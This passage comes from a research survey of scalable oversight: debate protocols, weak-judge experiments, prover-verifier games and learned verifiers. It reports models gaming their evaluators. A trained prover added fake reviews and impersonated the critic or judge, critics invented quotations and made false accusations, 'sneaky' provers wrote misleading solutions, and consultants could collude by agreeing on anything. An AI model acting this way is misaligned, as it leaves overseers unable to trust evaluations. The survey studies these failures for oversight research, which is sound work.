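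An honest Alice expects a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

and whose size is of order $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question. Alice could therefore answer up to a share $\eta\rho^{d+1}$ of questions wrongly without the bound showing that this costs her anything. The table shows how the bound weakens for $\rho=4$:

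| Depth $d$ | Honest reward, at least | Wrong answers the bound can't penalise, $\eta=0.001$ | Relative size of Bob that keeps this at 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 25.6% | 2,304 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | all | 65,536 |

Each extra round multiplies Bob's size by at least $\rho^2$, while the number of steps in the full argument grows by a factor of $q$. In deep debates, the protocol therefore takes less computation than checking every step only if $q$ is larger than $\rho^2 = 16$. Bob's size also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which exceeds $10^{15}$ even with 17 subclaims, the smallest number that meets this condition.

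Another theorem describes what training should converge to. It guarantees more than 95% correct answers at depth 4 if the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim in it, but each condition may fail on only about one question in 100,000. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to train Bob, because its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers.

Even small errors by the judge matter, because his answer carries the greatest weight. At depth 4, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 0.001. Suppose the judge is 0.2 percentage points too likely to accept a certain kind of claim, and Alice has noticed this but Bob hasn't. If she steers the debate to such a claim and says that Bob's estimate is too low, her expected payoff from the last round is 0.002. If Bob also learned the bias, this gain would disappear, but the debate would then settle on the judge's biased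 version of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

### A protocol whose cost depends on the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. This sensitivity depends only on the structure of the argument. If it exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

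Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so picking one of them at random finds a false subclaim with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. The sensitivity is the inverse of this bound, $66/17\approx3.9$. If she instead says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 50 and she loses under a limit of 4.

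For arguments of any form, Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge0$ and solves

$$\rho \;=\; \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1 \;\text{ for every set } B \text{ of errors that would reverse the conclusion.}$$

He then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's claim is false, her false subclaims must have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. He never has to know which subclaims are false, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

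Over $d$ rounds, the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates would catch a false claim with 95% probability. With 99 papers at each level, the full argument has 9.5 billion endpoints. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to learning about the judge through queries can do much better on the same argument. Bob and the judge together need at least 922 queries to be right 95% of the time.

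The guarantee is stronger than in prover–estimator debate because it holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, and Alice never loses if she is honest.

That last property assumes that the judge never errs. If he wrongly rejects one true endpoint in 1,000 at random, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 3,070 debates. The designer would have to compare Alice's loss rate with an honest debater's. If the judge's error rate is the same at every endpoint, a false claim still raises the number of losses, and enough debates will reveal it. If the error rate varies between endpoints and can exceed roughly $\rho^{-d}$, an honest Alice whose argument contains difficult endpoints may lose as often as a dishonest one who avoids them. This threshold falls as the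 debate gets deeper, so deeper debates need a more accurate judge.

Chen and colleagues object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate also assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They use a single prover instead.

### Learning from a judge who errs

The theorems above assume that honest debaters can predict the judge. In training, they have to learn to do so from the judge's verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how many wrong answers the debaters give while they learn. In each round, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer and exchange arguments, and the judge says which answer the arguments support. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answers.

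Competition can slow this learning down. In one example, each debater minimises the number of debates it loses in the worst case. Bob's worst case is losing every debate whatever he does, so he has no reason to challenge Alice, and the pair can keep giving the same wrong answer forever. Bob does challenge her if he instead aims to avoid losing debates he could have won. But in a second example, debaters with this goal can still answer half the questions wrongly, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore assume cooperation when they consider a judge who errs.

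Their first result concerns a judge whose verdict is right for three of the four possible pairs of arguments, with the exception varying unpredictably between questions. The correct answer is the same for every question. If the debaters argue at random and give the answer that most past verdicts favoured, their expected total number of mistakes is below nine, however many questions they face. Now suppose that in a random third of rounds the verdict is wrong whatever they argue. Verdicts are then right with probability $\frac23\times\frac34=\frac12$. The discrimination index is zero, so nobody can learn anything from the verdicts, and half of all answers are wrong. A third is a high rate of misjudgement, however, and at a lower rate the majority of verdicts would still favour the right answer.

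A second construction does damage with far fewer errors. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and there are $4d$ possible arguments. If the true answer is yes, one particular argument proves it. The judge says yes when either debater uses that argument and no otherwise. If the true answer is no, he always says no. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need $2d$ rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during this search, they make $d$ mistakes.

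Suppose the judge wrongly says no the first $k$ times he hears the decisive argument. The debaters can't rule out an argument until they have tried it $k+1$ times, so the search takes about $k$ times as long and the mistakes grow in proportion to $kd$. Each failed attempt makes "no" more likely, but Lechner and colleagues' calculation, which gives at least about $kd$ expected mistakes, treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely throughout the search. With this corrected, the construction forces at least about $kd/2$ expected mistakes.

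For $d=10$ and $k=10$, the debaters make about 50 mistakes in expectation over the first 200 rounds, although the judge misjudges at most ten of those rounds. Misjudging at most 5% of debates therefore makes about a quarter of the answers wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, $k$ wrong labels add only about $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms.

Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy for when $k$ verdicts are wrong. For any set of judges that debaters could learn with $d$ mistakes if every verdict were correct, the strategy makes at most $16kd$ mistakes in expectation. It runs $4k$ copies of the best learner for an error-free judge and answers with their majority. Each verdict goes to only one randomly chosen copy, so the $k$ wrong verdicts can mislead at most a quarter of the copies.

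The construction is a worst case. Only one argument can move the judge, and he errs in exactly the rounds in which he hears it. If many different arguments could convince him, he would be much harder to mislead in this way. The debaters also get no information except the verdicts. In this example, a single correct label would settle the question, so checking even a few debates against known answers could prevent most of the damage.

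## Debate experiments with weak judges

The theorems show when an honest debater can win, and experiments measure how often real judges side with that debater. Most experiments use a simpler form of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict instead of checking a single step. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to them, and the judge has more chances to make a mistake.

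### The first experiments with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the arguments, with quotations that a program had checked against the text. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. In *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, the figures were 54% and 78%. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

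Much of debate's benefit came from the debaters having read a story that the judge had not. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and several models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

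Consultancy was also easy to beat because the consultant often had to defend a wrong answer. When Kenton and colleagues counted only cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen, judges usually believed a consultant even when it was wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Neither study trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did, and the judge became more accurate, but the debaters still argued for assigned answers. In most later experiments, one model writes its own answer to a problem that the judge can also see, so these experiments can test whether debate improves the answers as well as the verdicts.

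### How a critic changes the judge's mistakes

Suppose Alice proposes an answer and a judge working alone accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The discrimination index $J$ is the difference, 0.35, which is how much Alice's chance of acceptance rises if she replaces a wrong answer with a right one. If Bob's criticism lowers the two acceptance rates to 90% and 30%, $J$ rises to 0.60. If he bluffs well enough to lower them to 50% and 30%, $J$ falls to 0.20. If Bob is paid whenever the judge rejects an answer, he prefers to bluff because the judge then rejects more right answers and just as many wrong ones.

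In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a critic that isn't rewarded for winning and may agree with the proposer. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the proposer's answer is correct. The table shows results from their follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which added mathematics problems. The scores are macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally.

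| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Answer only | With proposer's arguments | With critic too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
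| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because the judge does better with a critic than with the proposer's one-sided arguments alone. The critic helps in four rows when compared with a judge who sees only the answer. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the critic only offsets the harm done by the proposer's arguments.

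In the first three rows, the reported gains in balanced accuracy imply that $J$ was 0.26 to 0.29 higher than with one-sided argument. The Gemini and Qwen judges had accepted too many wrong answers, and improved mostly by rejecting more of them. Opus 4.5 had been too strict, and its largest change was accepting more right answers. Elasky and colleagues report an overall fall of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the false positive rate, with little change in the false negative rate. These figures are probably shares of all answers rather than of wrong answers, since $J$ could not otherwise have risen so much.

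Elasky and colleagues find that a critic helps if it classifies answers better than the judge does alone and if the judge checks the critic's claims. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying answers. The judge also did less checking when it had a critic. In the correct verdicts they reviewed, the judge worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one.

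Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic, and their scores were within three points of the critic's own. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that gap exists because critics are wrong more often on hard questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's opinion without checking it. A reader of the follow-up objected that this set-up is a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate. The results show that a stronger model's opinion can help a weak judge, but the experiments didn't test a critic that is rewarded for winning.

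### Training both debaters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reward the critic for winning. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's reward is another model's judgement of its work. This can lead to *reward hacking*, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its answers get worse.

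The task is to solve competition mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Alice and Bob are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays unchanged. It can solve 67% of the validation problems itself. Alice solves slightly fewer at the start but soon solves more.

In each round:

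1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If a share $r$ of the votes favours Alice, she earns $r$ and Bob earns $1-r$, minus any penalties for length or formatting.

The baseline removes Bob and rewards Alice according to the judge's votes on only her solution. Another comparison rewards her for matching the known answer. Debate and the baseline use that answer only for evaluation.

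Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less informative. Kenton and colleagues measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the verdict and the truth. If a share $\pi$ of answers is right and the judge accepts a share $s$, it equals

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{s(1-s)}},$$

so it is zero exactly when $J$ is. With Bob, this correlation stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

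Bob raised peak accuracy on the validation problems only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. With known answers, it reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. For a developer without known answers, avoiding the later decline matters more than the extra two points, because she can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In one of the baseline transcripts, Alice fooled the judge with a wrong answer and made-up reviews. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile one at a time, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 must come first and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might have been typed before lunch or arrive at any point in the afternoon. She followed her solution with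 the fake reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted her answer.

In the baseline, where Bob doesn't take part, Alice impersonated Bob or the judge in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. When Bob did take part, this behaviour didn't appear late in training. The judge's instructions mention Bob even in the baseline, so a baseline that never mentioned him might have led to a different trick.

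The comparison has some weaknesses. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking, so a baseline with the same settings would be a fairer test of how long the benefit lasts. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent. They pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, and ran the known-answer comparison only once.

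### What Bob learned

Alice still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob often found real gaps in her reasoning, but he also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a number had to be real or complex. He frequently conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did by the end, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions.

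His reward explains this. Debate gives Alice a reason to be right, but Bob has no reason to admit it when she is. Conceding then earns him close to nothing, while even a weak objection may win one or two of the eight votes.

In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques until he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also prevents Bob from properly explaining a subtle error.

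Alice may still have a useful incentive even if the critic misleads the judge. If an objection lowers the judge's acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, $J$ doesn't change, so she still gains as much by being right. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work in which the answers improved even though the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had achieved with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, though her rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

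### Whether the judge or the debaters fail

A judge may reach a wrong verdict because it ignored a good argument or because nobody made one. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong. The most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations, and a better judge would not have helped much in those cases.

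Kenton and colleagues separated the two causes by training Bob with known answers while keeping Alice fixed. Bob learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when he was rewarded for classifying Alice's answers, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

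*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) examined whether the critic needs training at all. It imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest made answers to programming questions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

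This null result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that critics who weren't trained alongside Alice did no better than the baseline, or did worse, but choosing among ready-made critiques is much weaker than training. A fixed critic may be good enough until Alice learns arguments that defeat it, as the Arcadia researchers also suggest. Their main analysis covered only 28 questions, and they say that sampling noise could hide a small benefit. Their critics also had no hidden reasoning, so they often raised and withdrew several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge was suspicious.

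In another null result, the debaters were too weak. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover–estimator debate, using much stronger models to judge the final subclaims. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate after training, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

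Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what gradient-based training can learn, and that small models are not the only cause. The evidence for this is weak because the prover barely changed and couldn't break a claim into relevant parts, so the experiment didn't test what behavior the incentives would produce. It does show that a capable judge can't make debate work when the debating models lack the necessary skills.

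### Asking the debaters to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that debate requires more than a weak judge can do. Debaters who can't change their answers always end in disagreement, so the judge has to decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that a judge who can't solve the problem picks between the two answers at random and is right half the time.

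In their alternative, two models, called consultants, look for the point on which they disagree. After each exchange, either one may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then chooses an answer.

Let $P_C$ be the probability that the consultants agree on the right answer and $P_W$ the probability that they agree on the wrong one. If the judge accepts any agreement and otherwise guesses between their answers, his accuracy is

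$$P_C+\tfrac12(1-P_C-P_W)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(P_C-P_W).$$

Collaboration therefore beats a debate with a guessing judge exactly when the consultants agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood. Jiang and colleagues derive this in a theorem that assumes the consultants are well calibrated, using a lemma that a consultant's error rate is at most four times its calibration score. As printed, the lemma fails for a consultant who is certain of the wrong answer and chooses it, because the score is then zero.

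The lemma does hold if the score compares a consultant's confidence in its answer with whether that answer is right, provided its confidence is at least 50%. But the measured scores average only 0.24 to 0.27 when weighted by how often each type of move occurred. At those scores, the lemma's upper bound on the error rate is between 97% and 110%, which guarantees almost nothing. The case for collaboration therefore depends on the experiments.

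The experiments used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The main judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered only 20% correctly on their own. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time with collaboration, 57.0% after reading the consultants' separate arguments, and 49.2% with debate. Always trusting the better consultant would have given 64.6% accuracy, but a developer would need some questions with known answers to identify that consultant.

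The debate average is close to the assumed 50%, but the individual results are not. With the same debaters, GPT-4o mini judged 69% of debates correctly on one set of science questions but only 33% on a set from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. So a judge who can't solve a problem may still recognise the better argument, or may be reliably misled by the worse one. Debate depends on arguments being easier to check than answers are to find, but the theorem assumes that a judge who can't find the answer can't check the arguments either.

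Collaboration helped most when the judge was weakest. With one pair of consultants, collaboration scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for two stronger groups of judges.

Collaboration also reduces the judge's role. GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the consultants agreed. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only about 38% because the consultants usually agreed on the wrong answer.

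Jiang and colleagues assume the consultants reason in good faith, and say that dishonest models would be a similar problem for debate. But a single dishonest consultant does more harm in collaboration. Suppose one consultant never gives up a wrong answer and talks the honest one into adopting it 30% of the time. A judge who accepts every agreement and otherwise guesses is right only 35% of the time. In a debate the honest model can't switch, so the same judge is right 50% of the time, and one who can follow part of the argument should do better.

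Jiang and colleagues did not train their models, and training would probably make this worse. If the judge approves nearly everything the consultants agree on, they can earn almost the full reward by agreeing on any answer, just as two students in the peer-prediction schemes can get paid for calling every proof correct. An opponent who is rewarded when the judge rejects an answer has a reason to break such an agreement, even if, like Bob, he also objects to correct answers.

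## Proof systems with a learned verifier

Debate needs a second model to find the flaw in an argument. An *interactive proof* can manage with one prover, because the verifier makes random checks that a false claim is likely to fail. Suppose a prover claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 50. To test the claim, the verifier flips a coin for each column of the answer and, in each row, adds up the entries whose columns came up heads. It then uses the two original matrices to compute what those sums should be. If the second column comes up heads, the sum for the second row is off by 1 and the verifier rejects the claim; otherwise it misses the mistake. Twenty checks with fresh coins miss it about once in a million times. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary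 method takes a billion multiplications, while each check takes about a million.

Each check rejects a wrong answer with probability at least one half. If the coins for every column except a wrong entry's own are held fixed, switching that column's coin from tails to heads changes the error in the entry's row sum by the amount the entry is wrong, so the error can't be zero both times. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions this test, Freivalds' test, as one whose chance of exposing a false claim is known however the prover behaves. The argument uses only the claimed answer and the coins, so a cleverer prover does no better, provided it gives its answer before the verifier flips the coins.

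A neural network could also learn to spot wrong products, but a 99.9% rejection rate on a test set would measure its performance only on the wrong products that particular provers wrote.

### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) keeps the verifier fixed and trains only the prover. A person writes the verifier for one kind of question and proves that it is sound. The model learns to give an answer and a proof that passes this verifier's check.

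The test case is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because $-1\times84+3\times30=6$. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is 6. It would reject a claim of 12 because 12 doesn't divide 30, and a claim of 3 because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6. No false answer has a valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

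The guarantee for the model itself is much weaker. If it convinces the verifier on a share $\beta$ of questions and the soundness error is $s$, it answers at least a share $\beta-s$ of questions correctly. Soundness holds for each question separately, but this bound is an average over some distribution of questions, and the model may fail to prove its answer to any particular one.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Without proofs, it gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. After learning from examples of accepted proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning based on whether the verifier accepted its proofs raised the share of proved answers to just under 80%. Adding the first steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples worked better, raising the share to 96.0%.

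At 60.3%, a user who trusts only proved answers would discard more than a third of the right ones but would never accept a wrong one. The prover's errors therefore reduce completeness but don't affect soundness. Gaps in the theory also affect only completeness. Amit and colleagues prove that learning from accepted proofs converges, but they assume a concave training objective, which neural networks don't generally have. If training fails, the model proves fewer answers.

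The drawback is that someone has to write a sound verifier for each kind of question. This is easy for common divisors, but a computer can also calculate those directly in a few steps. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, though this problem didn't require proofs. For most questions people ask language models, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier.

### Training the verifier as well

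*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains both the prover and the verifier. The verifier receives a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover receives one whenever the verifier answers yes, whatever the truth is. The hope is that the verifier learns to rely only on real evidence.

Whether this works in theory depends on the order of play. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can pick the right answer for that question and learns nothing about checking. The desired outcome is a *Stackelberg equilibrium* led by the verifier, in which the verifier commits to the way of checking that works best for it given the prover's best response. Anil and colleagues prove that the players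 are in such an equilibrium exactly when the protocol is complete and sound. Otherwise, the verifier could do better by switching to a sound way of checking, since the prover would respond with real proofs.

This proof assumes that the strategies the verifier can learn include a sound way of checking. It does not establish whether training finds that strategy, except in a toy problem with one-bit inputs.

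In one experiment, the verifier had to determine whether a small image contained a red or a blue plus sign, but had access to only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and tried to fool it, first by continuing to train the prover and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, was 1.0 in the first test and 0.99 in the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0 in both. These tests are much tougher than a fixed test set, but Anil and colleagues point out that hard-to-find false proofs might still exist.

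*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the equivalence between equilibrium and soundness no longer holds when the players can use a wider range of strategies. The paper restores the equivalence by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds and by scoring both players on the worst case over all inputs instead of the average.

Their experiments don't use this worst-case score. GPT-4o mini decided whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover, and both models trained on conversations from earlier rounds. Accuracy was about 11% higher than with a verifier trained alone. There were also fewer programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, the closest the experiment comes to measuring the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

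In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round, a small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A large prover then learned to write convincing correct solutions in a "helpful" role and convincing incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on a mixture that included these solutions.

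Verifiers smaller than the prover became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new sneaky provers against them, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded after the first round, at least within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round four. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

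They also prove a theorem like the one by Anil and colleagues, but it assumes that the prover can use any deterministic strategy and that training reaches an equilibrium, neither of which is true of language models. Their definition of soundness covers only provers from the same model family, and they say there is "no simple way" to test even all of those. When an attack fails after 8,000 steps, it can be useful to know that the attack would need more steps than that to fool the verifier, but someone might be willing to run 80,000.

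The training also left the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to be right. People with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, although that second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, keeping the same answer.

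*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) covers a case between these two extremes. It gives conditions under which a learned verifier accepts no false argument for most problems drawn from a fixed distribution. The prover can write any argument, but it can't choose the problem. The result requires a finite set of legal reasoning steps, and the verifier may reject some correct arguments. I expect free text to violate the finiteness requirement in practice, since the number of possible sentences is enormous.

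### Learned verifiers for mathematical proofs

Several recent systems use learned verifiers for proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between training a verifier and a proof-writing model, using each to improve the other. The verifier sometimes invented faults, so the system adds a second check on its criticisms, called meta-verification. This mainly protects completeness, because invented faults lead the verifier to reject good proofs. The system performs strongly on competition problems, but no theorem guarantees that its verifier rejects false proofs.

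The main practical problem is getting reliable labels. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agreement of several language models, with people auditing the results. If the models all miss the same kind of error, they label it as correct, and only the human audit can catch this. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead labels each step with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Verifiers trained on its 10,634 proofs did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels.

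After training, the *LeanPRM* verifier reads ordinary language without using Lean, so it has no stronger guarantee than other learned verifiers, even though its training labels come from a formal checker. Its examples of bad proofs are all mistakes that Claude models made, and *LeanPRM* acknowledges that these may cover too narrow a range of errors.

### When repeating a check helps

Repeating the matrix test works because the verifier makes new random choices each time, so a wrong answer that passed once is no more likely to pass again. With a learned verifier, we have to assume that its mistakes are independent from one repetition to the next.

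Three copies of the model that recorded forecast events did no better than one when their errors were identical. Errors that are mostly shared are nearly as bad. The table is for checks that each accept 10% of false claims. With mostly shared errors, every check accepts the same 8% of false claims and errs independently on the rest:

| Checks (majority decides) | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
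|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 8.0% | 10% |

More checks remove the independent part of the error and leave the shared part.

Zhang and colleagues work out what repetition can guarantee when the verifier is a person who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. They need a bound on each kind of error that holds in every round, whatever the prover has said so far, but they don't assume that the rounds are independent.

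For example, suppose someone does the matrix test five times by hand and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. If she makes a mistake in at most 1% of checks, a false claim passes all five at most 3.3% of the time, and a true claim passes at least 95% of the time. If she makes a mistake in up to 5% of checks, those bounds become 4.0% and 77%. Extra checks make false claims less likely to pass, but each one adds a chance of rejecting a true claim.

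A language model could replace the person only if it had such a bound for every prover strategy, and Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually measure only average performance. In their simulations, a verifier model questioned another model about difficult science problems. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

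### The limit of drawing more answers

A developer can also repeat the other half of the process, by drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then

$$\Pr[\text{right}\mid\text{accepted}]=\frac{0.05\times0.95}{0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.05}=\frac12.$$

After 50 draws, there is a 99% chance that the verifier has accepted at least one answer, but an accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as right. Further draws don't make accepted answers more reliable. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26%.

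Requiring each answer to pass three checks by the verifier would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to 99.7% if the verifier's errors were independent, but the share stays at half if the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers. Unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare the outputs, behave in this second way because rerunning them gives the same result.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on programming tasks. They drew at least 50 programs per task from each model, used the ordinary unit tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the unit tests but failed the hidden tests. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower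 than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could never match GPT-4o by drawing more programs.

Drawing more answers can do harm if wrong answers are harmful. Suppose the same verifier is used on a mix of tasks, half of them easy, with 80% of answers right, and half hard, with 1% right. Accepted answers are right 99% of the time on easy tasks and 16% of the time on hard ones. After three rejections, the task is almost certainly hard. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should then give up. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when they ignored the compute needed to draw answers, and it could be zero when mistakes were very harmful.

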